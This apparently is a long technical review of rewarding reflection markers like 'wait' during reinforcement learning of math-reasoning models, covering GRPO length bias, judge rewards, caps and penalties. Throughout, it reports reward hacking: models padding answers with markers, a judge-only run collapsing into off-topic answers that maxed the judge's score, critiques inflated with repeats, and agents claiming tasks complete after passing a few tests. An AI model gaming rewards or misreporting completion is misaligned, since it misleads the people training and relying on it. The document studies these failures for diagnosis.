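### A reflection reward that kept rising

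Wang argues that the reflection reward was essential to the 73.8% score on MATH-500, based partly on the reward's steady rise during training and its faster rise in the 7-billion-parameter model, which also gained more accuracy than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. But training is supposed to raise whatever is in the reward, so the curve would look the same whether the models had learned to check their work or only to write more of what the reward detects. Larger models also often gain more from training, with or without a reflection term.

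Wang's other reason is the 4.4-point gap between his run and one without the reflection reward by Open R1, a project to reproduce DeepSeek's training in the open. Wang chose the training problems with this comparison in mind, but to isolate the reward's effect, the two runs would also have to match in starting model, prompt, number of steps, sampling settings and grading code. A difference in any of these can move a score by a few points. Even if they all matched, each score would have a standard error of about two points because the test has only 500 problems. If the two errors were independent, the gap would be only about one and a half times its own standard error.

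Wang's other results make a simple success story harder to believe. The same three-part reward was applied to four starting models, with these scores on MATH-500:

| Starting model | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, not fine-tuned | 58.6% | 73.8% |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 66.2% | 57.6% |
| 1.5B, not fine-tuned | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| 1.5B, fine-tuned | 58.2% | 50.0% |

GRPO with the reflection reward made both fine-tuned models worse by more than eight points. Wang attributes the drop to a mismatch between the large fine-tuning dataset and the smaller one used for GRPO, which is plausible, but the models may also have learned to add reflection markers just to earn the reward. They were fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so they probably wrote "wait" often before GRPO began, which gave GRPO many markers to reinforce. Wang reports no marker counts that could test this. A run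 with the weight of the reflection term set to zero would have shown much more about the reward's effect than the comparison with Open R1.

### The missing experiment and its nearest relatives

The simplest test would give a fixed bonus for each "wait" or verification step and compare the result with an otherwise identical run without the bonus. There seems to be no published example for mathematical reasoning. Deng and colleagues report good results, but their reward only penalises answers with an unusually low density of markers and doesn't keep rising as markers are added. Teams whose plain bonus fails have little reason to publish, so the published runs may look better than the typical attempt.

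*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the most closely related experiment, which rewarded words for things in an image instead of words for reflection. The models were trained on safety questions about pictures. To a reward that took the answer into account, the researchers added credit for citing visual evidence, which a program detected by matching keywords. Reward hacking stayed level or rose at every model size. Models could now earn credit by mentioning the right objects without basing their answers on them, which the original reward had not made possible. When the researchers kept the extra credit but used a more reliable verifier to check the evidence, the effect reversed.

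Only the method of verification changed, so the comparison suggests that a keyword test can do harm even when the thing it is meant to detect is worth rewarding. Reflection words may be different, because writing "wait" can make a model more likely to reconsider, whereas naming an object doesn't put it in the picture.

A bonus for the verdict at the end of a check can also make a model check less. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model generates an image, inspects it, and either edits it or declares it done. The paper compares two training runs with the same starting point, prompts, and random seed. One run subtracted 0.5 whenever the model declared a wrong image done. The other added a bonus for correctly declaring an image done and a penalty of 0.5 for editing an image that was already right.

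After 500 updates, the run with the bonus reached 79% accuracy and the run without it reached 82%. The bonus-trained model got 116 images wrong and had declared 112 of them done. Under the penalty alone, the model had to be certain of an image before stopping was worthwhile, but with the additions, a 50% chance of being right was enough. The model therefore stopped working on images that it could still have repaired.

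These figures imply a test set of about 550 images, so the difference is about 17 images from a single seed. The researchers also changed two things at once, and the penalty for unnecessary edits may have caused part of the difference. Yao and colleagues saw a similar shortcut in an earlier experiment that gave partial credit for passing some of a task's tests. Their agents learned to pass a few tests and then claim the task was complete.

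### Credit from a judge

A judge model that reads the whole answer is harder to game than a word list, and the best results in this area come from using one. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems. A second model, GPT-OSS-20B, compared each solution with a reference and scored its reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers told this judge to look for correct and clearly demonstrated steps and did not mention self-checking. They computed one advantage from correctness and another from the judge's scores among correct rollouts only, then added the two.

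On OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, the model reached 51.3%, compared with a peak of 46.3% for a model trained on the outcome reward alone. On problems that both models solved, 47.7% of the first model's answers contained an explicit verification step, compared with 22.7% of the second model's.

Tan and colleagues think the habit grew because the judge gave higher scores to answers that included verification. They compared the judge with three human graders on 332 correct answers that the model had written before training. Answers with a verification phrase averaged 0.88 from the judge and 0.86 from the humans, and answers without one averaged 0.84 and 0.83. The difference was almost the same for both, so the phrases don't seem to have inflated the judge's scores relative to the humans'. But training had not yet rewarded the model for exploiting any weaknesses in the judge.

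At least some of the added verification was real, in that it would have caught a wrong answer. When solving log₂(log₂(2x − 2)) = 2, both models find x = 9, but only the judge-trained one puts 9 back into the equation and confirms that the left side equals 2.

Still, the verification rates cannot show that checking made the model more accurate. They cover only problems that both models solved, so the other model reached the same answers with about half as much verification. A more informative measure would be how often a check turned a wrong answer into a right one. The judge also rewarded sound reasoning in general, so better first attempts may account for most of the gain.

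The judge's scores did matter, however. When Tan and colleagues gave correct answers random scores instead and left the rest of the method unchanged, accuracy ended at 37.4% with three possible scores and 38.5% with five. In the same set of runs, it ended at 43.0% with the outcome reward alone and 49.7% with the judge's scores. They did not try replacing the judge's scores with a count of reflection markers, which would have been close to the missing experiment.

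When the judge's score was the only reward, training collapsed. Accuracy rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps, then stagnated while the answers grew much longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, and the judge's average score rose to the maximum of 1.0. The researchers sampled three of the collapsed model's answers to a hard number theory problem. All three began with sensible work, then switched to the same unrelated exercise about two vectors, solved it neatly, and gave 2 as the final answer instead of the correct answer, 1.

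Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something closer to the empty check when training reward models. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, they trained models to read two responses to a prompt, critique them and choose the better one. A wrong choice earned 0, while a right choice earned 1, plus a bonus if another language model judged the critiques similar enough to a human reviewer's.

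At first, the team measured similarity by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. Recall does not penalise extra points, so the model wrote an excessive number of them. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell. The team switched to F1, which also penalises points the human didn't make. This worked for a while, but late in longer runs the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its answers became excessively long, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for choosing the right response fell. The team then instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments before measuring similarity.

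This account is an engineering note, not a controlled experiment, but it documents the whole pattern of inflation in a judge-based reward. The task probably made the problem worse, because a model with only two options can often choose correctly for bad reasons. The same team found that 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices came with flawed critiques, while correct answers to MATH-500 problems rarely came with invalid reasoning. An outcome reward should therefore protect less against empty checks on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions than on problems with many possible answers.

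A stronger judge reduces false credit but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training runs on medical and scientific questions in which a judge marked which items on a grading list each answer met. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, its scores rose sharply, while those of a reference panel of models improved much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two sets of scores stayed close, but the panel still rejected 15–21% of the newly credited items in medicine and 19–28% in science. These are lower bounds, because the researchers counted an item as wrongly credited only when every model on the panel rejected it.

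### What to log

A curve of the total reward would hide most of these failures. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each marker earns 0.05. A model with 70% accuracy and two markers per answer has an average reward of 0.80. If its accuracy falls to 60% but it uses eight markers per answer, its average reward rises to 1.00. The developer needs a separate curve for each reward term to see that accuracy has fallen.

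*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) has a good example of what to plot. It tracks reward, answer length, repetition and accuracy on test problems over the course of training. With two learned rewards for individual reasoning steps, the reward rose quickly as the answers became repetitive and test accuracy declined. For a marker reward, the corresponding curves can be read roughly like this:

| Marker reward | Outcome reward | Held-out accuracy | Likely reading |
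|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Rising | Checking may be helping, or the model is improving for other reasons |
| Rising | Flat | Flat | Inflation, or real checks on problems the model already solves |
| Rising | Rising | Flat or falling | The gains don't carry over to new problems |
| Rising | Falling | Falling | The model is giving up accuracy for markers |

Held-out accuracy is accuracy on problems not used in training. If measuring it requires a judge, that judge should be different from the one that supplied the reward, since the model may have learned to exploit the reward judge's mistakes.

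A rising marker count proves little on its own. During training with a 2025 method called *SRPO* (not the *SRPO* that uses reflection tags), words such as "recheck", "wait" and "another approach" became more frequent. Its developers took this as a sign that the model was learning to verify its work. If the reward had counted these words, the same rise could have come from the model adding them just to raise its score.

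Counting each reflection word separately helps because "wait" can dominate a combined count. Separate counts also make it easier to notice when a model is only replacing an unrewarded phrase with a rewarded one. The most frequent words differ between models. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) lists them for several models, and "hold on" and "verify" appear for Qwen3-4B-Thinking but not for GPT-OSS-20B or the finance model Fin-R1.

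The counts are more useful when combined with correctness. *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* compares the accuracy of answers with and without reflection words. Suppose 40 of 100 answers contain such words, and 18 of those 40 are correct, as are 42 of the other 60. Accuracy is then 45% with the words and 70% without them. Models reflect more on hard questions, so this gap doesn't show that reflection did harm. Comparing rollouts from the same GRPO group is fairer because they all answer the same question.

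A developer could check whether the model catches more errors by repeating the test Kou and colleagues ran on OLMo-3. At regular points in training, the model would continue some solutions with a planted mistake and some without one. If the use of "wait" increases equally after both, the model is probably just using the word more. If the model corrects more of the planted mistakes without introducing errors into more of the correct solutions, its checking has improved.

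The log should also include the share of groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, since a marker reward has the most influence in those groups. In the outcome-only run by Tan and colleagues, the share of rollouts with an advantage of zero rose from about 40% to 69%, an example of the growth in uniform groups that the formula predicts.

Finally, a run has to be long enough for the problem to appear. If Tan and colleagues had stopped their judge-only run after 300 steps, they would have seen rising accuracy and no collapse. The repeated critiques also appeared only late in training. Yao and colleagues trained for 400 steps and Prime Intellect's keyword runs lasted 100, so neither result rules out later changes.

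## Why do answers grow longer, and what does the extra text do?

Every check takes up tokens, so a reward for checks also rewards length. But answers can also lengthen during reinforcement learning when nobody rewards reflection. Longer attempts are sometimes more accurate, and GRPO averages its updates in a way that favours longer answers when the answers are wrong. A developer who sees answers growing therefore can't tell from length alone whether the reward for checks is responsible.

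### The price of a check in tokens

Suppose an answer takes 600 tokens without checking, each check adds 30 tokens and contains one marker, and the model must stop at 8,192 tokens. The table shows the reward from three forms of marker reward, with λ set to 0.05 for presence and count. The density column shows markers per token, before any weight is applied.

| Checks | Tokens | Presence | Count | Density |
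|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 630 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0016 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.0167 |
| 180 | 6,000 | 0.05 | 9.00 | 0.0300 |
| 253 | 8,190 | 0.05 | 12.65 | 0.0309 |

The presence reward counts only one check, so the answer grows by only 30 tokens. The count reward increases with each check up to the token limit. At that limit, checks make up 93% of the answer and add over 12 times as much reward as being correct. If the model shortens each check to 10 tokens, it can fit 759 of them.

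Density cannot exceed one marker per 30 tokens here. The first 20 checks bring it to half of that maximum, and the next 160 add 4,800 tokens for a smaller gain. The model could also reach the 20-check density with a 120-token answer, by cutting its solution to 60 tokens and adding two checks. A density reward can therefore make answers shorter, and a developer who watches only for longer answers would miss the damage.

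A fixed penalty per token doesn't cap the count reward. With a reward of 0.05 per check and a penalty of 0.001 per token, a 30-token check still earns 0.02, while a 60-token check loses 0.01. The model would learn to keep each check under 50 tokens and to write as many as fit within the token limit. To stop the growth earlier, the penalty per token has to rise with the answer's length. The token limit does little to limit the growth, because an unfinished answer loses an outcome reward of 1, which 20 markers replace.

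### Early rewards for length

In early 2025, several teams rewarded length directly. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a Llama-3.1-8B model that they had first fine-tuned on another model's long solutions. Their reward ranked short correct answers highest, then long correct ones, then long wrong ones, and short wrong ones last. They wanted the model to think longer about questions it was failing. Training was steadier than with a plain outcome reward. When they changed the settings so that longer correct answers earned more, length grew explosively.

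With enough training, even the steadier version led the model to pad its answers to hard questions with repetition. If a model can't solve a question, length is the only part of such a reward that it can still improve, just as markers are the only part it can improve when every answer in a group is wrong. The word "alternatively", which the team counted as a sign of trying another approach, became rarer. The team added a penalty for repeated word sequences and applied it only to the repeated tokens. Answers then became shorter and test results improved. A penalty like this catches literal repetition, but not a model that checks the same result five times in different words.

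A month later, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, compared a length reward with a keyword reward. Both gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The length reward then added the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum, while the keyword reward added 0.05 for each "however", "but", "wait", "verify" or "alternatively", up to 20 of them. Apart from the cap, the keyword run is close to the missing experiment with a fixed bonus per reflection word.

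The length reward and the keyword reward both made answers longer, the length reward more so. Performance fell under the length reward and three other methods of encouraging length, but not under the keyword reward. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to unfinished answers, since fewer responses ended within the length limit as they grew. When Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the same length reward in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, 52.9% of answers reached the limit by step 54.

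The keyword result is less encouraging than it looks, because accuracy that merely holds up as answers grow would also fit marker inflation.

### Growth without a marker reward

When only the outcome is rewarded, answers grow longer if longer attempts succeed more often. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B without rewarding length or reflection. Its answers started at about 500 tokens and grew, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.08% to 37.08%. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long answers improved from 28.67% to 39.33% while its answers became slightly shorter. The team concludes that longer answers result from improvement rather than cause it.

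Answers can also grow too long. Yeo and colleagues tested two models with a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer. Both models lengthened their answers until they hit a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and training accuracy fell to near zero.

Some of that growth may have come from the loss, the formula that turns advantages into updates. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over rollouts, so each token in a rollout with advantage A and length T is weighted by A/T. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 500 tokens long and the other 5,000, each token gets −0.002 in the short answer and −0.0002 in the long one. Training therefore discourages the short answer's text ten times as strongly per token. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones.

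Liu and colleagues identified this length bias and removed it in Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of by each answer's length. They found the same bias in five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO builds on. One was OpenRLHF, which Yeo and colleagues used. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, still recommends dividing by a constant.

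Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that in GRPO the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance, and that the bias does more harm in a variant called GSPO. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training questions lengthen answers because they produce more wrong rollouts. But the number of wrong rollouts can't be the whole explanation, because a group's advantages sum to zero however many of its answers are wrong.

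A better explanation may be that wrong answers are usually longer. Chen and colleagues found that one model's wrong answers to MATH problems averaged 10,485 tokens, while its right ones averaged 3,792. Dividing by length would then weaken penalties more than rewards, and long wrong answers would receive only light penalties.

The experiments mostly suggest that the effect is real. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compares two versions of a related training method. The version that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than the one that learned only from right answers. The bias predicts this result, but learning from mistakes could also lengthen answers for other reasons. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the bias in the same way, but its performance trends stayed the same with the unbiased version, so the bias may affect length more than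 accuracy.

Liu and colleagues tested the loss more directly by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers grew in both runs while the reward was rising. Once the reward's growth slowed, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO's mostly stopped growing. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of accuracy. The division by length therefore isn't needed for the early growth, but it probably causes much of the late growth. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

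The penalty for drifting from the reference copy can also make answers longer. In a run that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Yeo and colleagues saw answers shorten and then lengthen again, but never beyond their original length. The model moved closer to the reference copy as its answers lengthened, so it may simply have been reverting to its original behavior.

### Telling the causes apart

Four training runs would separate the effect of the marker reward from that of the length bias. All four should use the same starting model, questions, token limit, drift penalty and treatment of the standard deviation.

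| Reward | Loss divided by each answer's length | Loss divided by a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Outcome growth and length bias | Outcome growth |
| Outcome and markers | All three causes | Outcome growth and marker reward |

The difference between the columns estimates the length bias, and the difference between the rows estimates the marker reward's effect. The two effects could interact, so two runs with a marker reward are better than one. Several seeds per cell would show how much of each difference is noise. The comparison by Liu and colleagues covers only the top row.

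A developer with a single run can still look for clues about why answers grew longer. Growth from the marker reward should roughly equal the number of added markers times the tokens per check. It should also appear on questions the model always solves, where an outcome reward provides no learning signal. The length bias should mainly lengthen wrong answers and continue after accuracy levels off. Useful growth should come with higher held-out accuracy, especially on questions the model used to fail. These clues aren't conclusive, because a habit learned on one kind of question can spread to others.

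### What late checks accomplish

Even without a reward for reflection markers, reasoning models check their work far more often than they find mistakes. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps in solutions by four reasoning models. Reflection often made up about a third or more of the steps, and its share was highest on MATH-500, which is easier than the AIME sets. The paper separates "rethinks", which change the approach, from "rechecks", which test an existing result. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up about 40–58% of reflections, and 85–95% of those rechecks only confirmed the existing result.

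A check that confirms a result isn't necessarily wasted, since nobody knows the outcome in advance. If 10% of rechecks find an error, an answer with ten rechecks contains one correction on average. The share of rechecks that find errors also varies. In a collection of 10,000 rechecks that the same team built from older competition problems, about 30% had found or corrected an error. Harder problems or the way the team assembled the collection could explain the difference.

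Long and colleagues tested what rechecks contribute by interrupting them. When a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, the program inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. Interrupting every detected recheck shortened answers by 11–13% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.4–2.5 percentage points, depending on the model, so the rechecks evidently helped.

The main method is more selective. It looks up the 30 most similar past rechecks and interrupts only if more than 80% of them were unnecessary.

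| Model | Change in length | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −8.6% | +0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −7.75% | −0.88 |
| QwQ-32B | −8.9% | +0.57 |

Accuracy stays roughly level, but the savings are modest. The paper's headline saving of 20.3% comes from interrupting every recheck on MATH-500, where the selective method saved at most 16.8%. The wording of the interruption also mattered, because after a bare "No need to check" the model sometimes wrote another "Wait" and started checking again.

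Deng and colleagues removed late text from finished solutions. They took answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to five sets of mathematics problems and had a 32-billion-parameter model find the first passage that contained the correct answer. They deleted the reasoning after that passage and had the original model state its final answer. This removed 24% of the tokens, and average accuracy went from 80.39% to 80.61%. The choice of which text to remove mattered, since simply keeping the first 80% of each solution's reasoning lowered accuracy to 74.52%.

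The averages don't show a loss of 2.2 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Deng and colleagues put the excess text at 37% on the three easier sets and 17% on the two harder ones. Those figures seem to combine two versions of the test, one of which gave the detecting model the correct answer. Without the answer, the cuts were about 32% and 13%. In both cases, a larger share of the model's text was unnecessary on the easier problems.

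Truncation is less likely to lower accuracy in this test than in one that cuts after the first answer, right or wrong. If the first answer is wrong, a good detector leaves the rest of the solution in place, so the model can still correct itself. Long and colleagues quote results for an earlier method, First Try Matters, which stops Qwen3-8B's reasoning after its first candidate answer. It saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Most of the text after a first answer doesn't change the final answer, but a small part of it corrects mistakes.

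### Penalising text after the answer has settled

*APR* (Chang, Zhu et al., 2026) measures how much a model writes after reaching its final answer. It defines the "answer-stable tail" as everything from the first sentence that contains that answer to the end of the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the tail averaged 39.8% of the reasoning in correct responses and 42.5% in wrong ones, so the model goes on confirming its answers whether or not they are right.

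On MATH-500, the model's first complete answer matched its final one 95.78% of the time. Chang and colleagues infer that later checks contribute almost nothing. But if every change in the remaining 4.22% had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the later text would have raised accuracy by 4.22 percentage points, which is more than many training methods gain. The later text may also include some genuine reconsideration, because a model can reach an answer, try another and then return to the first.

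A model can also fail a question it has solved if it keeps writing until it runs out of tokens. Many of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses were unfinished when they reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. On average across four problem sets, 23.2% of these unfinished responses already contained the correct answer, and 60.9% of the text in those responses came after it.

The team then trained models with this reward, where L is the length of the tail in tokens:

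- correct answer: 1 − βL
- wrong answer: 0

With β at 0.0002, a correct answer with a tail of 1,400 tokens, about the average in Chang and colleagues' training samples, receives a reward of 0.72. With β at 0.0005, the same answer receives 0.30, and a correct answer with a tail longer than 2,000 tokens scores below a wrong one. Like λ, β cancels out in groups where every answer is correct, so they trained with DAPO, which discards those groups.

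Responses became 52.8% shorter for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 56.7% shorter for the 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy on five problem sets rose from 44.7% to 52.0% for the smaller model and from 55.2% to 61.6% for the larger one, which the paper reports as relative gains of 16.3% and 11.5%. Part of the improvement probably comes from more responses finishing within the evaluation's limit of 8,192 tokens. The smaller model improved by about 10 points on AIME 2024 and 18 on another competition set, where it had often reached the limit, but didn't improve on MATH-500.

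It is also unclear whether penalising only the tail is better than penalising overall length. In the same evaluation, DLER-R1-1.5B, another team's model trained under a general length constraint, shortened its answers by 51.7% and improved accuracy by 22.7% in relative terms, more than the APR model. However, 23.0% of its reasoning was still tail, compared with 14.2% for APR.

### When extra length helps

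Some of the strongest evidence that length can help comes from a reward that never looks at whether the answer is right. Xin and colleagues gave 1 for correct mathematical formatting and added a length term. With x as the answer's length divided by the maximum of 3,072 tokens, the term is:

- up to half the maximum: 1 − (1 − 2x)²
- beyond half the maximum: 1 − 2(2x − 1)²

The length term rises from 0 to 1 at 1,536 tokens, then falls to −1 at the limit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8% on three problem sets when trained with the format reward and the length term, compared with 51.6% with the format reward alone and 53.0% with an outcome reward. Much of the lead over the outcome reward comes from solving two more of the 30 AIME problems. Adding the length term to the format reward also raised a Llama model's score by about five points, but it made almost no difference for a 72-billion-parameter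 Qwen model.

Answers first became shorter as the model learned the format. Late in training they grew by 14.0% while average accuracy rose by 10.5%. Reflection words also became more common, especially on harder problems. The length term rewarded longer answers, so the growth is no surprise, but the accuracy gain suggests that some of the extra text helped. When the researchers moved the length term's peak down to a tenth of the maximum, answers kept shrinking, and accuracy fell after an early rise.

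Raising the limit on answer length doesn't always improve results when the amount of training is fixed. Yeo and colleagues found that a limit of about 8,000 tokens worked better than either 4,000 or 16,000. They think a model needs more training examples to learn to use the higher limit.

Xin and colleagues also measured repetition, the problem that had spoiled the earlier length reward. It fell sharply in the first 15 steps and stayed low even as answers later grew longer. But it fell under the outcome reward too, mainly because both models stopped repeating their final answers in stacked boxes. Some answers were still repetitive. In one published example, the model has to find a number specified in the question as nonzero. It gets zero, writes that it will solve the equation "step by step again", and gets zero again with the same lines of algebra.

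## Do caps, floors and correctness conditions stop the inflation?

A developer can cap the reward for markers such as "wait", so that markers beyond the cap add nothing, or give the reward only when the final answer is right. A low cap limits how many markers are worth writing, and a correctness condition stops the model from trading accuracy for markers, but neither distinguishes real checks from empty ones.

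### A penalty for too few markers

The best published results for a keyword reward come from Deng and colleagues, who weren't trying to make a model check more. They wanted to shorten the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and found that a reward for brevity made the model stop checking its work on easy questions. To prevent this, they added a third term to the rewards for correctness and brevity:

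R = min(0, D / D₀.₂ − 1)

Here D is the answer's reflection density, with closely spaced keywords counted as one. D₀.₂ is the density that 80% of the answers in the training data exceeded, one keyword per 225 tokens. An answer without keywords gets −1, an answer at half of D₀.₂ gets −0.5, and any answer at or above D₀.₂ gets 0.

Under GRPO, this penalty below a floor is equivalent to a capped bonus. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so adding 1 to every reward changes nothing, and R has the same effect as min(1, D / D₀.₂). Chen and colleagues' keyword bonus was also capped, at 20 keywords. Deng and colleagues set their cap at a level that most answers already reached. If every rollout in a group is above that level, the term is the same for all of them and doesn't affect training.

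Below the threshold, though, the reward is easy to game. The length term is 1 for the shortest answer in the group and 0 for the longest. Suppose the model gives four right answers to an easy question:

| Answer | Tokens | Keywords | Correctness | Length | Reflection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | −1 | 1.00 |
| The same answer plus "wait" | 101 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
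| Two real checks | 300 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Four real checks | 500 | 4 | 1 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

An answer can earn the highest reward without checking anything. In any answer of up to 225 tokens, a single "wait" earns a reward of 1, the same as being correct. In longer answers, the model can also reach the threshold for this reward by cutting other text.

### How the penalty worked in training

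The training runs turned out better than this example suggests. Deng and colleagues tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. The "refined" length reward in the table goes only to right answers, while the original also gives wrong answers up to 0.5 for being short.

| Training reward | Average accuracy | Tokens, relative to the original model |
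|---|---|---|
| No further training | 80.39% | 100% |
| Correctness only | 81.24% | 102% |
| Correctness and length | 76.88% | 57% |
| Correctness and refined length | 77.38% | 51% |
| Correctness, length and reflection | 81.64% | 84% |
| Correctness, refined length and reflection | 82.13% | 72% |

The reflection term raised accuracy by about 4.8 points with either length reward. Refining the length reward added about half a point, with or without the reflection term. The reflection term therefore accounts for nearly all of the increase from 76.88% to 82.13%, but it also made answers longer.

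The effect was largest on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, where the original model wrote a keyword about every 105 tokens. Training with the length reward increased the gap between keywords to 814 tokens and shortened answers to about 420 tokens, so at most about half of them can have contained a keyword. Accuracy fell from 91.66% to 85.97%. With the refined length reward and the reflection term, the gap was 142 tokens and accuracy was 92.72%. On the much harder AIME problems, the length reward increased the gap only from 85 to 99 tokens, and accuracy didn't fall.

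The choice of training questions may explain this pattern. Before training, the team sampled four answers to each candidate question and kept the questions with at least one right answer. On about 63% of those, all four answers were right. In such groups, the length reward alone determines the update unless another term opposes it. (The team skipped groups in which every answer was wrong.)

The model doesn't seem to have exploited the reward much. Its GSM8K answers still averaged 880 tokens and about six keywords, though four keywords would have been enough to avoid the penalty. In the truncation test described earlier, 19% of the trained model's tokens came after the first apparent answer, compared with 24% before training, so the model didn't learn to pad the end of its answers with extra confirmations. But training lasted only about 1,900 steps, and Deng and colleagues expected answers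 to keep getting shorter if it continued, which would bring the model closer to the range where a single "wait" is enough.

This is the strongest case for a keyword reward, but it is narrow. The reflection term mostly repaired damage caused by the length reward. Compared with training on correctness alone, the best model was only 0.89 points more accurate, and slightly worse on the three easier problem sets. Most of the lead came from the 30 AIME problems. No run used the correctness and reflection rewards without the length reward, so the results don't show whether the reflection term would help a model that isn't rewarded for brevity.

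The threshold also has to be low. Deng and colleagues tried the original length reward with a threshold of one keyword per 157 tokens, which 40% of the training answers didn't meet. Average length rose from 84% to 97% of the original, and accuracy fell from 81.64% to 80.97%. On GSM8K, answers became longer than before training. The change in accuracy is small enough to be noise, but the extra text had no visible benefit.

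### A penalty for too many markers

A developer can also push in the other direction. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a method called ARLCP that penalises reflection keywords and length in right answers. Its reward is:

- right answer: 1 − a × f(keywords) − (0.2 − a) × f(length)
- wrong answer: 0

The function f compares an answer with the right answers to the same question. If the answer is z standard deviations above their average, f = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so an average answer gets 0.5 and one far above average gets nearly 1. The weight a is 0.05 for an answer with up to 40 keywords, 0.10 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 above that. The two penalties add up to less than 0.2, so every right answer scores above 0.8, which is higher than any wrong answer scores.

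The weight on the reflection penalty triples as the number of keywords in an answer rises, and the researchers use that number to measure complexity. The weights therefore make the penalty harsher on complex problems, although the researchers describe it as more lenient on them. Any leniency has to come from f. An answer with 90 keywords loses 0.075 for them if the correct answers to that question also average 90, and 0.132 if the correct answers average 50 with a standard deviation of 20.

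Training with this reward shortened the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by 53.1% and raised its average accuracy on five problem sets by 5.8 points. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the changes were 35.0% and 2.7 points. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* also reports what happened when the researchers removed or fixed parts of the penalty for the smaller model:

| Penalty | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length |
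|---|---|---|
| Full method | +5.8 | −53.1% |
| Keywords only | +5.6 | −29.6% |
| Length only | +1.4 | −58.1% |
| Both, with fixed weights of 0.1 | +5.5 | −47.5% |

Penalising keywords accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, and adjusting the weights adds little. Part of the gain probably comes from answers finishing before the 16,000-token limit, since the original model's AIME answers averaged over 12,000 tokens. That can't be the main reason on GSM8K, where answers averaged about 1,000 tokens and accuracy still rose from 78.46% to 87.34%.

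One team gained accuracy by penalising keywords and another by penalising their absence because they were correcting opposite problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote too many checks to begin with, while the length reward used to train Deng and colleagues' model was removing too many. Neither result supports rewarding more markers without limit.

The training algorithm also mattered. With GRPO, ARLCP lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.71 points and cut length by 65.2%. The researchers therefore used RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which may have caused the failure by magnifying small differences in reward between right answers, as in the earlier all-correct example. This is a plausible guess, since the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the division.

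### When checking disappears from view

Penalising markers can lead a model to drop useful checks, which is the opposite problem to inflation. ARLCP counts 13 words and phrases, including "wait", "verify", "but" and "hmm". A model can lower the count by dropping needless checks, by dropping useful ones, or by writing "Is that right?" instead of "Wait, is that right?" The keyword count in the training logs would fall in the same way in all three cases.

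In one reassuring published example, the problem is to write a double sum in terms of two known series, p and q, and the answer is p − q. The original 7-billion-parameter model reaches this answer, gets a conflicting result by another method, tests it numerically and finally returns to p − q, after 9,713 tokens and 115 reflection keywords. The trained model needs only 1,479 tokens and eight keywords, and it still double-checks its steps. Its higher average accuracy also suggests that most of the missing checks weren't needed. However, average accuracy could rise even if some of those checks, though they rarely found anything, would occasionally have prevented a serious mistake.

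The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar penalty used in training Mellum2 Instruct. Its developers wanted to keep the language of private reasoning, such as "hmm" and "let me think", out of ordinary responses. They reduced the reward for right answers in three steps as the number of such words grew. Near the end of training, responses to mathematics questions contained an average of 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty.

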